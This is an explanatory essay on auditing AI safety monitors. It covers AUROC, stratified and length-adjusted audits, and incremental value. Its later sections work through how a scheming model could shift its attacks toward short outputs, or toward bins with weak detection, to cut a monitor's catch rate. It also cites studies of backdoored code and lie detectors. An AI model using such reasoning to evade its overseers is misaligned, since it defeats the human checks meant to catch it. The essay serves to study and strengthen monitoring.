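# Testing whether an AI monitor adds information when the monitored model can change the baseline features

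## What a redundancy audit of a monitor measures

In AI safety research, a monitor is a system that reads an AI model's outputs, its written reasoning or its activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to an answer) and gives each output a suspicion score. Nobody can check by hand everything a coding agent or a chatbot produces, so people review the outputs with the highest scores and let the rest through. This works only if the score carries information about misbehaviour, so researchers test monitors on outputs already labelled as either attacks, in which the monitored model deliberately misbehaves, or benign.

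A redundancy audit tests whether a monitor separates attacks from benign outputs better than a simple property such as length does. If the attacks in a collection happen to be longer than the benign outputs, a program that counts characters will also do well, so a monitor's good result may not show that it adds information beyond length.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

In an invented test set of 100 attacks and 1,000 benign outputs, a monitor scores each output from 0 to 100 for suspicion. Someone must choose a threshold, and the monitor flags every output whose score reaches it. If the monitor flags 40 of the attacks at a threshold of 70, its detection rate is 40%. If it also flags 20 of the benign outputs, its false-positive rate is 2%. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

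Researchers often want a figure that does not depend on the threshold. The usual one is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (Inácio, Rodríguez-Álvarez and Gayoso-Diz, 2020) explains that this area equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting one half. This interpretation matters most for an audit. The invented test set contains 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 pairs of an attack and a benign output. If the attack scores higher in 75,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.75. Chance performance is 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1.

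A monitor with a high AUROC can still have a mediocre detection rate when few false positives are allowed. In *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors*, Debsarkar and Nahata (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 score programs from 0 to 100 for backdoors, meaning code that passes its tests but returns a wrong answer on an input the attacker chose. On 54 programming problems, its AUROC against backdoors written by older models was 0.958, but it caught only 78% of them at the threshold that flagged 2% of the honest programs. That threshold rests on two of 99 honest programs, so the 78% is imprecise. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection inside language models, uses AUROC as its main measure but notes that a lie detector in real use would need a strict limit on false positives.

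### How a character count can pass for a monitor

A baseline feature is a property of an output, such as its length or topic, that predicts misbehaviour in the test data and can be measured easily, without looking for misbehaviour. Such features can be very strong predictors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that on a related problem, telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones, output length alone reaches an AUROC of 0.965 on one set of competition mathematics problems.

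To test detection of misbehaviour itself, Debsarkar and Nahata used a standard set of honest and backdoored programs. They fitted a simple classifier to the frequencies of words and word pairs in the code. Without running the programs, it scored 0.806, higher than 20 of the 24 open-weight language models that earlier work had prompted as monitors on the same data. The median monitor scored 0.610. A second classifier, which saw only the problem's difficulty, number of test cases and statement length, scored 0.766. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because they trained on data from the benchmark and the monitors did not, but the monitors still did poorly.

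Now suppose a monitor's score simply rises with length. It may be an expensive language model that writes a paragraph of reasons for each score, but if longer outputs always end up with higher scores, it ranks every pair exactly as a character counter would. That monitor is redundant. Its incremental value, the gain in a performance measure when its score is added to what the baseline already gives, is zero. (If length alone had an AUROC of 0.75 and length plus some other monitor reached 0.83, the incremental value of that other monitor would be 0.08.)

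This kind of redundancy is hard to spot from the monitor's design. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* gives the example of a signal that counts hedging expressions such as "maybe" and "wait", and so appears to measure doubt. It predicts the correctness of one model's answers with an AUROC of 0.807, but after a regression removes the part explained by length, the AUROC drops to 0.474, slightly worse than chance.

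An audit can also show that a monitor depends little on a baseline feature, even when its design suggests redundancy. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026), the detector's score is a sum over the words of an answer, so it scales with length by construction. Removing length still changes its per-answer AUROC by at most 0.01, with one exception that falls from 0.88 to 0.81. A strong baseline on a dataset therefore does not show that the monitors tested there are redundant. Debsarkar and Nahata make this point about their own result. The labels can be predicted without finding a backdoor, but whether a given monitor predicts them that way remains open until that monitor is audited.

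### A stratified audit, step by step

The audit is usually stratified. Researchers group outputs with similar values of the baseline feature into bins, or strata, and compare attacks with benign outputs only within each bin, where the feature can do little to tell them apart. Matching and regression are other ways to control for the feature.

The auditor first chooses a baseline feature, and a poor choice makes the audit worthless. On Debsarkar and Nahata's standard set, code length alone scores 0.473, no better than chance. An audit against length there would pass almost any monitor that beats chance, including one that relies entirely on word frequencies. Length is a useful baseline in four of the five agentic settings they examined, where a model carries out longer tasks with tools, because character count separates the classes there, with scores of up to 0.802.

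Bins can follow output length or a category. In *UMAS*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) cut output length into quartiles to test the detection of wrong answers from groups of cooperating language models. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for coding agents that cheat, for instance by deleting the test that exposes a bug, and used each programming problem as a bin. The number of bins may not matter much. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) varied it from 5 to 20 in a length-matched comparison, and no AUROC changed by more than 0.021.

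A feature still varies within wide bins. In the test by Li and colleagues, length alone had an AUROC of 66.28% on the raw data and still had 56.04% within length quartiles, because outputs in the same quartile differ in length. A monitor in such an audit therefore has to beat the baseline's AUROC within the same bins, not just 50%.

The auditor then computes an AUROC for each bin from the pairs in it. A bin with only attacks or only benign outputs has no such pairs, so it drops out. Jiang and colleagues lost 76 of their 315 test problems this way, leaving 239. The audit doesn't measure how the monitor behaves in the lost bins, which is easy to miss when the summary is a single number.

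Last, the auditor averages over the bins, and there is no agreed set of weights. Jiang and colleagues weight every problem equally. Li and colleagues weight by the size of the bin. The covariate-adjusted curve that Inácio and colleagues describe weights each bin by its share of the positive cases, which here means the attack mix, the shares of all attacks that fall in each bin. The choice can change the verdict. Cut the invented test set into a short bin with 20 attacks and 700 benign outputs and a long bin with 80 attacks and 300 benign outputs, and suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.9 on the short outputs and 0.6 on the long ones:

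| Weights | Short bin | Long bin | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Size of bin | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Attack mix | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The attack mix arguably has the most practical meaning. Inácio and colleagues explain that the curve it produces gives the overall detection rate when each bin's threshold is set to give the same false-positive rate. But any average can hide a bin where the monitor performs poorly. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for a lie detector on two models. When the lies are split by origin, the detector picks out instructed lies almost perfectly but barely picks out those the model told unprompted.

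### Pairs from the same bin and pairs from different bins

The arithmetic behind the audit is short. Every pair of an attack and a benign output either comes from one bin or straddles two. Write $p_b$ for the share of attacks in bin $b$ (so the $p_b$ together are the attack mix), $q_c$ for the share of benign outputs in bin $c$, and $A_{bc}$ for the probability that a random attack from bin $b$ scores higher than a random benign output from bin $c$, ties counting half. The pooled AUROC, over all pairs at once, is then

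$$\text{AUROC} = \underbrace{\sum_b p_b\, q_b\, A_{bb}}_{\text{same bin}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{b \neq c} p_b\, q_c\, A_{bc}}_{\text{different bins}}$$

The split comes from research on fairness, where the bins are groups of people. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, defined the cross-group term, which they call xAUC, to find scores that wrongly rank members of one group against members of another. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the split for two groups, and *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) gives the same split using counts of pairs instead of shares.

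A score that depends only on the bin gives every output in a bin the same value, so every same-bin pair is a tie and every $A_{bb}$ is exactly one half. Such a score can therefore beat chance only on pairs from different bins. Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) prove this for any grouping in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*. They also show that no score that depends only on the bin can do better than one that ranks the bins by their share of positives.

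In the invented test set, attacks make up 80 of the 380 long outputs and 20 of the 720 short ones, so the best score based only on these length bins ranks long outputs above short ones. There are 100,000 pairs of one attack and one benign output. In 38,000 of them, both outputs fall in the same bin, so they tie and count half, adding 19,000. The score correctly ranks the 56,000 pairs with a long attack and a short benign output, and misranks the 6,000 with a short attack and a long benign output. The total is 75,000 out of 100,000, an AUROC of 0.75.

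The length rule's pooled AUROC is 0.75, the same as the monitor's at the start. Suppose the monitor does read for misbehaviour and gets 0.75 on pairs from any combination of bins. Its pooled AUROC still matches the length rule's, and the two can be distinguished only by their scores on same-bin pairs, where the monitor gets 0.75 and the length rule gets 0.5.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested systems that check an AI-written statement about a patient's X-ray against the patient's report and a cited reference text. A baseline that never receives the report reached an AUROC of 0.966, higher than every off-the-shelf language model and every public checker they tried. On pairs that differ only in the report, it scored 0.500, which is chance, because it cannot see the difference. In a companion experiment on food allergens in recipes, the trained checker's AUROC of 0.934 was below the 0.968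 attainable without reading the recipe. But it scored 0.792 on pairs that differ only in the recipe, so it does use the recipe. Comparing only pooled figures would have overrated the X-ray baseline and underrated the allergen checker.

### When the monitored model sets the feature

This audit treats the outputs as given, with their lengths and the mix of attacks fixed by how they were collected. That assumption is reasonable for medical patients, who cannot change their age to affect a test result.

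In machine learning, a "policy" is whatever maps a situation to an action, which here is the monitored model itself. A scheming policy is a model that pursues a hidden aim and chooses its behaviour with the monitoring in mind. Audits of this kind treat it as an adversary. It can affect the measurement without knowing in detail how the monitor works, because it can set some of the baseline features. The user sets the programming problem, so the model cannot leave a bin of the sort Jiang and colleagues used, but it writes the output and largely decides its length.

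Movement is a shift in the attack mix that occurs when the adversary changes the baseline feature of its outputs. In the invented test set, 20% of attacks are short and 80% are long. If a model wrote only long attacks, the attack-mix average in the table would drop from 0.66 to 0.60, even though the monitor and its AUROC within each bin stayed the same. The adversary's best response is the bin, or mix of bins, that serves it best given the monitor it faces. An ordinary test set gives no reason to expect its attacks to match this best response, since the models that produced them may never have been choosing among bins.

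The audit computes the same-bin AUROCs from outputs whose lengths were already fixed, and weights them using an attack mix that a scheming policy could replace. What can we learn about such a policy from an audit on fixed data?

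## How movement between bins makes the audit misleading

When a scheming policy changes the length of its outputs, it changes how many attacks fall in each bin. It may also change how often the monitor catches attacks within a bin, which is much harder to predict from the recorded data.

### The mix effect and the within-bin effect

Write $w_b$ for the share of attacks in bin $b$ (the $p_b$ of the AUROC formula above) and $d_b$ for the detection rate there. Overall detection is

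$$D = \sum_b w_b\, d_b$$

After movement the shares are $w'_b$ and the rates $d'_b$. Add and subtract $\sum_b w'_b d_b$, which is detection under the new mix at the old rates, and the change falls into two parts:

$$D' - D = \underbrace{\sum_b (w'_b - w_b)\, d_b}_{\text{mix effect}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_b w'_b\,(d'_b - d_b)}_{\text{within-bin effect}}$$

For an invented example, take 1,000 recorded attacks and some monitoring already in place that leans heavily on output length:

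| Bin | Recorded attacks | Recorded share | Detection rate | Share after movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | 5% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 250 | 25% | 60% | 30% |
| Long | 700 | 70% | 90% | 10% |

The monitoring catches 5 short attacks, 150 medium ones and 630 long ones, so overall detection is 78.5%. If the adversary shifts to the mix in the last column while the monitoring and its detection rate in each bin stay the same, overall detection falls to 6 + 18 + 9 = 33%, a mix effect of −45.5 points.

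(If the monitoring caught attacks equally often in every bin, the mix effect would be zero however far the attacks moved.)

Economists use a split of this kind, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to explain income gaps between groups. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, apply it to machine learning in the same order as here, first changing the mix while keeping the old rates. In their example, a model that predicts hospital readmission does worse on heart-failure patients than on patients in general. If the heart-failure patients are mostly of kinds the model already handled badly, the usual fix is to retrain it on reweighted old data. If the model does worse than before on the same kinds of patients, someone has to collect new data.

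The order is partly a convention, since weighting the change in rates by the old mix would shift some of the total from one effect to the other. This order is convenient for an audit because the auditor can estimate the mix effect using only the recorded rates and a guess at the new mix. Everything about the rates that can't be determined from the recorded data is then part of the within-bin effect.

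The formula above can't forecast what happens when attacks move into a bin that was empty in the test set. If the test set contains no short attacks, for example, there is no short-bin rate to use. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) point out in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* that old and new rates are comparable only at feature values that occur in both datasets. One of their examples is a model that predicts employment, which was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. They use a separate term for poor performance on kinds of people who are rare or absent in the training data, because reweighting can't supply examples that nobody collected.

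### Tests whose detection rate depends on who takes them

Medical researchers have known about the mix effect for decades. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein. A test's sensitivity, the medical name for its detection rate, depends on which patients take it. For instance, a pregnancy test would appear more sensitive at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where more of the pregnancies are very early.

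*Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) describes a real case in which pathologists looked for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in biopsies from patients with indigestion. With a genetic test as the reference, they found 100 of 104 infections in a Portuguese sample (96.2%) but only 63 of 95 in a Mozambican one (66.3%). The same experienced pathologists read both sets. Among the infections that both methods found, 5.0% in the Portuguese sample and 20.6% in the Mozambican one were mild, with few bacteria to see.

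That looks like a mix effect, and Lunet and colleagues think it may explain the gap. It is unclear how much of the gap it explains, because the pathologists could grade only the infections they saw, and nobody knows how many of the 32 they missed in Mozambique were mild.

A scheming policy can shift its attacks towards whichever bin has the lowest detection rate, whereas these patients did not choose how dense their infections were.

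Misbehaviour in AI systems is easier to detect in some plausible bins than in others. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) examines 2,000 probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, and finds that their performance depends on the kind of deception. On one dataset, using a probe matched to the kind of deception raised the AUROC from 0.374, which is worse than chance, to 0.697. If the bins are kinds of deception, a single probe may work well in one bin and be useless in another.

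Short outputs are the weak bin in the invented example, but not necessarily in practice. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studies how well a model's written reasoning reveals what produced its answer. Raising the maximum response length in training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens (word fragments) made the reasoning less revealing in mathematics and code. A training limit differs from the length of a single output, but the result runs against the intuition that more text helps a monitor.

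### The bin with the fewest attacks

The short-bin rate in the invented example comes from 5 attacks caught out of 50. Its 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion in a small sample, runs from about 4% to 21%. This uncertainty hardly matters on the recorded mix because short attacks are 5% of the total, so going from one end of the interval to the other changes overall detection by less than one percentage point.

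After movement they make up 60% of the total, so the same interval leaves a ten-point range for overall detection, from about 30% to 40%. This holds even if every attack that moves behaves like those already in its new bin. An auditor who reports 78.5% with a narrow margin of error is describing a mix of attacks that the adversary no longer uses.

This situation will be common. When longer outputs are treated as more suspicious, length is a strong baseline if attacks are rare among short outputs and common among long ones. A dataset on which length predicts attacks well will therefore tend to have few attacks in the short bin, which is the bin that movement can fill.

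### Attacks that move may differ from those already in the bin

The example so far assumes that the catch rate in each bin stays fixed, but it may change. Suppose the adversary makes the same 1,000 attacks as before, but with the new mix of lengths. Then 600 are short, and at least 550 of these would otherwise have been longer. The monitoring may not catch these shortened attacks at the same rate as the original 50 short ones.

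In strategic classification, people change their own features to get a better decision from a classifier. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, show that the effect of these changes depends on whether the feature causes the outcome or merely correlates with it. Their model also penalizes changes, which limits who moves. People who change a feature that merely correlates with the outcome keep their old outcome, so the share of people at each feature value shifts and so does the outcome rate there. Only the shares shift if the feature causes the outcome and is independent of unobserved causes, because people who change it then take on the outcome rate of their new value.

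Their outcomes are labels such as spam or not spam. The reasoning carries over to an audit if we take the outcome to be whether the monitor catches an attack. The same table can then lead to very different results:

- Length causes the misses. A short output, say, simply gives the monitor too little to read. A long attack that becomes short is then as hard to catch as the original short ones. The within-bin effect is zero and overall detection is 33%.
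- Length only goes along with the misses. The recorded short attacks happen to be of a kind that the monitor misses at any length. A long attack that becomes short is then still caught 90% of the time. If 550 long attacks become short and 50 become medium, the monitoring catches 500 of the 600 short attacks, or 83%, and 65% of the medium ones. Overall detection is still 78.5%, because a within-bin effect of +45.5 points cancels the mix effect.

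Both cases produce the same recorded data, so an auditor cannot tell which one holds by reweighting the data. The actual situation may also fall between the two.

It may also lie outside that range. If the monitor catches only 2% of the 550 newcomers and the medium and long rates don't change, the short-bin rate falls below 3% and overall detection falls to 28.6%. The 33% from reweighting is therefore not a lower bound.

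Horowitz and Rosenfeld simulated users changing their features in a real spam dataset. One method anticipated these changes but assumed that they could never turn spam into something legitimate or the reverse. By its own estimate it was 91.2% accurate, but its actual accuracy was 84.0%.

The best evidence of a within-bin effect for monitors of AI models comes from Debsarkar and Nahata, who kept the programming problems and the honest programs fixed and replaced older models' backdoors with new ones by Claude Sonnet 5. If each of the 54 problems is treated as a bin, the attack mix is the same before and after the replacement, so the mix effect is zero by construction. At the threshold that flagged 2% of the honest programs, detection fell from 78% to 61%.

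I wouldn't lean hard on that figure, and the next few caveats explain why.

The 95% interval for the 17-point drop runs from almost nothing to 32 points. The monitor was also Sonnet 5, which may treat its own code differently, and a new attacker is not the same as one attacker that moves between bins. Before Debsarkar and Nahata removed backdoors that did not work, the drop was 40 points on the full set of 99 problems, though some of the difference comes from the problems that the checks removed. Anyone who collects fresh attacks to measure $d'$ needs to check that the attacks work.

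### How the verdict on redundancy can reverse

In the three-bin example, a team could add one of two monitors at the same false-positive rate. Monitor C raises detection only in the short bin, from 10% to 60%. Monitor D raises detection only in the long bin, from 90% to 98%.

| | Short | Medium | Long | Gain on recorded mix | Gain after movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in place | 10% | 60% | 90% | | |
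| With C | 60% | 60% | 90% | 2.5 points | 30 points |
| With D | 10% | 60% | 98% | 5.6 points | 0.8 points |

If the team considers a monitor redundant when it adds less than five points, it will keep D and discard C based on the recorded data, but make the opposite choice after movement between bins.

A moderate shift can change the ranking. C adds more than D once the short share exceeds 16% of the long share. If the medium share stays at 25%, this happens when the short share rises from 5% to a little over 10%, meaning that about 54 attacks in 1,000 have moved from long to short.

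This happens because incremental value on fixed data multiplies the improvement in each bin by the number of recorded attacks in that bin. C improves detection where the existing monitoring is weakest, but its measured value is small because the dataset has few attacks there. Weighting the bins equally would put C ahead even without movement, at 16.7 points against 2.7, but equal weights are also just a guess at the mix of attacks. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) develops one alternative, which is to look for the worst mix within some limit.

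The 30 points for C depend on the assumption that there is no within-bin effect. If length is only correlated with the misses and doesn't cause them, the existing monitoring still catches 500 of the 600 short attacks after movement between bins, and C can add at most 10 points.

Movement between bins can also lower the baseline's score. In the two-bin test set of the previous section, the length rule and the monitor that reads for misbehaviour both had a pooled AUROC of 0.75. If 80% of attacks are short instead of long and the benign outputs stay the same, the length rule drops to 0.45, slightly worse than chance. The monitor still scores 0.75 if its rates hold. Judged by pooled AUROC, the monitor now looks clearly useful instead of redundant, even though it hasn't changed.

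A baseline can flip like this without an adversary. Debsarkar and Nahata trained a classifier without giving it any code. It scored 0.766 when they fitted it on problems within the test set, where backdoored problems had about half as many test cases as honest ones. It scored 0.298 when they fitted it on problems outside the test set. Many of the honest programs outside the test set came from problems with only two or three test cases, so the classifier had learned to associate few test cases with honest programs, the reverse of the pattern in the test set.

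### Equal AUROC in every bin is no protection

A monitor with the same AUROC in every bin can still be unsafe when attacks move between bins. The AUROC within a bin compares attacks only with benign outputs from that bin, while a monitor in use often applies one threshold to all outputs.

Suppose scores in each bin follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Benign outputs average 0 in the short bin and 1 in the long bin, and the two bins hold equal numbers of them. Attacks score 1.81 higher on average than benign outputs in the same bin. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the AUROC in both bins is

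$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.81}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.90$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

For the monitor to flag 1% of all benign outputs, a single threshold must be about 3.08. At that threshold, it flags 0.1% of short benign outputs and 1.9% of long ones. Long attacks score 2.81 on average, just below the threshold, and the monitor catches about 40% of them. Short attacks score 1.81 on average, and it catches about 10%.

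An adversary that switched from only long attacks to only short ones would cut detection from 40% to 10%, but the stratified AUROC would stay at 0.90 however the bins were weighted. If each bin had its own threshold, set to flag 1% of that bin's benign outputs, the monitor would catch about 30% of attacks in either bin, and the adversary would gain nothing by moving between them.

The stratified audit discards pairs of outputs from different bins, which would have shown a warning sign. A long attack outscores a short benign output 98% of the time, but a short attack outscores a long benign output only 72% of the time. Pairs like these reveal when scores are generally higher in one bin than in another.

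*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in classifiers that flag toxic comments. In one of its simulated cases, every comment that mentions a certain group gets a lower score, whether or not it is toxic. The classifier still separates toxic from harmless comments within the group, but a threshold that works for other comments misses toxic ones about the group. A small shift does no harm if toxic and harmless scores are far enough apart that one threshold still separates them in every group.

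Besides comparing pairs across groups, Borkan and colleagues compare one group's positive cases directly with the other's. In the example above, a random long attack scores higher than a random short attack 76% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean no shift.

Such gaps also appear in real data. In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, a heart-disease risk score has an AUROC of 0.768 both among women and among everyone else. But the probability that it ranks a positive case above a negative one is 0.795 when only the negative case is a woman, and 0.737 when only the positive case is.

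The effect of the shift depends on the threshold. The AUROC of Debsarkar and Nahata's monitor fell by only 0.053 when the newer backdoors replaced the older ones, but its detection rate fell by 19 points at a 1% false-positive rate, 17 points at 2% and 8 points at 5%. The interval for the 8-point drop includes zero. To learn whether movement between bins would help the adversary, an auditor has to compare the bins' detection rates at the threshold the monitor will use.

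## The case for auditing on fixed data

Auditors should test a monitor on fixed data before testing it against an adversary that adapts, even if a scheming policy can overturn the first verdict by writing shorter outputs. If the monitor has no information beyond length, there is nothing for an adversary to remove, and an auditor can find that out with little effort and no assumptions about what the adversary wants. The auditor can also run every candidate monitor on the same outputs, which isn't possible if the adversary responds to each monitor with different attacks.

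### Incremental validity in psychology

Psychologists met this problem with personality tests and job interviews. A test may predict job performance and still be a waste of money, because the application form predicts it equally well. In 1963 the psychologist Lee Sechrest proposed that a test for practical use should predict better than the information people routinely collect anyway, a requirement he called incremental validity. *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) reports that he wanted, at a minimum, a gain over a brief case history, simple biographical data and a short interview, and ideally also over simpler and cheaper tests. In an audit of a monitor, length and topic take the place of the biographical data, and a classifier of word frequencies could serve as the simpler test.

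Some expensive sources of information fail this requirement. Hunsley and Meyer report that a 1984 review by Garb found only 32 studies that met its criteria. In those studies, a long personality questionnaire improved some predictions, but adding videotapes of interviews to the transcripts did not. The tapes presumably held plenty of information about the patients, but the transcripts already contained whatever was useful for the predictions.

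A warning in the same literature weakens the case for fixed data. Wiggins wrote in a 1973 textbook that a gain measured at one base rate (the share of positive cases) may not carry over to a setting with a very different one. When attacks move from long outputs to short ones, the base rate in each bin changes.

### Matching, stratifying and regression adjustment

Researchers who study biomarkers, which are measurable substances in the body that indicate a disease, need to separate a marker's information from that of a patient's age or sex. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, give the example of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. Men with prostate cancer tend to be older than men without it, and older men tend to have higher PSA. When researchers pool men of all ages, PSA's measured accuracy therefore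 includes some of what a doctor could predict from age alone.

Researchers who use matching deal with this when they choose the data. For each man with cancer, they pick one or more men of the same age without cancer. An auditor would pair each attack with a benign output of about the same length. This saves money when a monitor is expensive to run, because it doesn't score the benign outputs left out. In *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, Janes and Pepe (2008) found that in many settings matching is the most efficient way to sample by such features.

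Matching on length isn't enough unless the analysis also adjusts for length. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, long outputs score higher than short ones and the AUROC within each bin is 0.90. If an auditor matches attacks and benign outputs so that half of each are short, the pooled AUROC is only 0.87, because half of all attack-benign pairs contain one short and one long output, and a short attack often scores below a long benign output. Janes and Pepe point out in the 2006 paper that an unadjusted curve from a matched study is biased downwards.

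A stratified audit avoids this bias and estimates the same quantity whether or not someone matched the benign outputs first.

Regression adjustment is useful when narrow bins would hold too few outputs. The auditor models how benign scores vary with length, then replaces each score with its percentile among benign outputs of the same length. A suspicion score of 70 might be at the 99th percentile for a short output but only the 80th for a long one. The AUROC of these percentiles is the length-adjusted AUROC.

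Huang, Pepe and Feng (2013), in *Logistic Regression Analysis with Standardized Markers*, put the adjusted score into a regression that separates the baseline's contribution from the marker's. Write $x$ for an output's length and $u$ for the share of benign outputs of that length that have a higher score. Then

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{attack} \mid u, x) = \operatorname{logit} P(\text{attack} \mid x) + G(u, x)$$

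where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The term $P(\text{attack} \mid x)$ is the prediction from length alone, and $G$ is the adjustment that the monitor's score makes to it. Huang and colleagues prove that $G$ is the logarithm of the slope of the ROC curve among outputs of length $x$.

This gives a good argument for fixed data. When attacks move to a new length, they change how common attacks are at each length, and so change $P(\text{attack} \mid x)$. But $G$ stays the same if the attacks that move get scores like those of attacks already at their new length, and an auditor can estimate $G$ from recorded outputs. The weak point of the argument is that it assumes there is no within-bin effect.

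### Performance within bins and incremental value

A monitor's performance within bins is a different quantity from its incremental value, although both seem to measure information beyond the baseline. *Accommodating Covariates in ROC Analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) treats them as separate uses of a feature such as age. A simple model in Janes and Pepe's 2006 paper shows how the two quantities can differ.

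Suppose length, on a suitable scale, and the monitor's score are both normally distributed with variance 1 in each class, and have correlation $\rho$. On average, attacks are $\mu_L$ higher on length and $\mu_S$ higher on the score. Among outputs of equal length, the gap in score between attacks and benign outputs, in standard deviations, is

$$d = \frac{\mu_S - \rho\,\mu_L}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

The best combination of length and score separates the classes by $\sqrt{\mu_L^2 + d^2}$. For any of these gaps $g$, the AUROC is $\Phi(g/\sqrt{2})$.

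Janes and Pepe plot two cases with $\mu_L = 1.5$, where the baseline alone has an AUROC of 0.86. In the first, the marker is weak but nearly uncorrelated with the baseline ($\mu_S = 0.5$, $\rho = 0.1$), with an AUROC of 0.64 on its own. In the second, the marker is strong but highly correlated with the baseline ($\mu_S = 1.5$, $\rho = 0.9$), with an AUROC of 0.86 on its own. Once the baseline is held fixed, both markers have an AUROC of 0.60, and each raises the baseline's AUROC by less than 0.01. The large difference between the markers' own AUROCs comes almost entirely from overlap with the baseline.

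The formula also shows what happens to a monitor with a constant AUROC of 0.75 among outputs of equal length when the baseline varies:

| Length alone | Monitor at equal length | Length and monitor together | Incremental value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The monitor is equally good in every row. When length alone scores 0.95, the monitor has few errors left to correct. If an adversary makes its attacks the same length as benign outputs, length no longer distinguishes them, and the monitor's incremental value rises to 0.20 or more, provided it still performs as well at each length.

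Incremental value can also be large when average performance within bins is poor. Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.9 on short outputs and 0.1 on long ones, with half the attacks in each bin. Its average AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. But a regression that includes length and an interaction between length and score can reverse the scores of long outputs, which makes the monitor very useful.

Matching prevents a direct estimate of incremental value because it removes the baseline's signal. In the two-bin test set, there are 20 short and 80 long attacks among 700 short and 300 long benign outputs, and length alone has an AUROC of 0.75. If the auditor matches one benign output to each attack, both classes have 20 short and 80 long outputs, so length alone gets 0.5. A monitor that gets 0.75 whichever bins the attack and the benign output come from then seems to add 0.25 on the matched set.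 On the full test set, if the monitor's scores are normally distributed, the best combination of length and monitor gets about 0.85, so the monitor adds only about 0.10.

Matched data generally have this problem. *Selecting Controls for Assessing Interaction in Nested Case-control Studies* explains that cases and controls matched on a variable no longer differ on it, so researchers cannot estimate that variable's own effect from them. An auditor can avoid this by recording the lengths of all the benign outputs left out, which takes little effort, and reweighting the matched ones to the original mix. In *Estimating improvement in prediction with matched case control designs*, Bansal and Pepe (2013) simulated studies that draw a matched subset from a larger cohort. They found that matching made most measures of improvement more precise but made some less precise.

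### Incremental value on 1,255 agent runs

*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the incremental value of language models that grade the work of AI agents. These models assess quality rather than misbehaviour, but the statistical question is the same as for a monitor.

Small open-weight agents worked on 158 tasks from seven Python code repositories. Each task was to write a regression test, a short program that fails while a particular bug is present and passes once it is fixed. The agents could read files, search the code and run draft tests on the buggy version, but never saw the fix. They produced 1,255 trajectories, each a complete record of what an agent wrote, which tools it used and what the tools returned.

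Yan and colleagues used a baseline of information that any team would already have. One part was the terminal status, which records whether the submitted test ran and whether it failed on the buggy code. The other was resource use, measured by the text processed, the time taken and the number of turns.

The outcome to predict was sealed, meaning neither agents nor judges had the material needed to work it out. Yan and colleagues applied the real fix, checked that the test now passed, and repeated the run to confirm it. They then applied an unrelated change to the code and checked that the test still failed. Of the 1,255 trajectories, 722 ended in a test that ran and failed on the buggy code, but only 208 of those met the sealed standard. Most of the other 514 had failed for reasons unrelated to the bug.

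The five judges were versions of the open-weight model Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters (4B to 32B). One of the two 14B versions could reason before it answered. Each judge rated a trajectory from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as how specific the test was to the bug, and these ratings were averaged to give the judge's score. Yan and colleagues then used logistic regression to predict the sealed outcome with and without that score. They always tested the regression on a repository they had not used to fit it.

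| Judge | AUROC alone | Gain over status and cost | 95% interval | Gain when the baseline also has counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.642 | 0.014 | −0.011 to 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 8B | 0.676 | 0.020 | −0.014 to 0.060 | 0.006 |
| 14B | 0.665 | 0.023 | −0.006 to 0.065 | 0.008 |
| 14B, reasoning | 0.700 | 0.018 | −0.012 to 0.057 | 0.010 |
| 32B | 0.728 | 0.050 | 0.013 to 0.095 | 0.020 |

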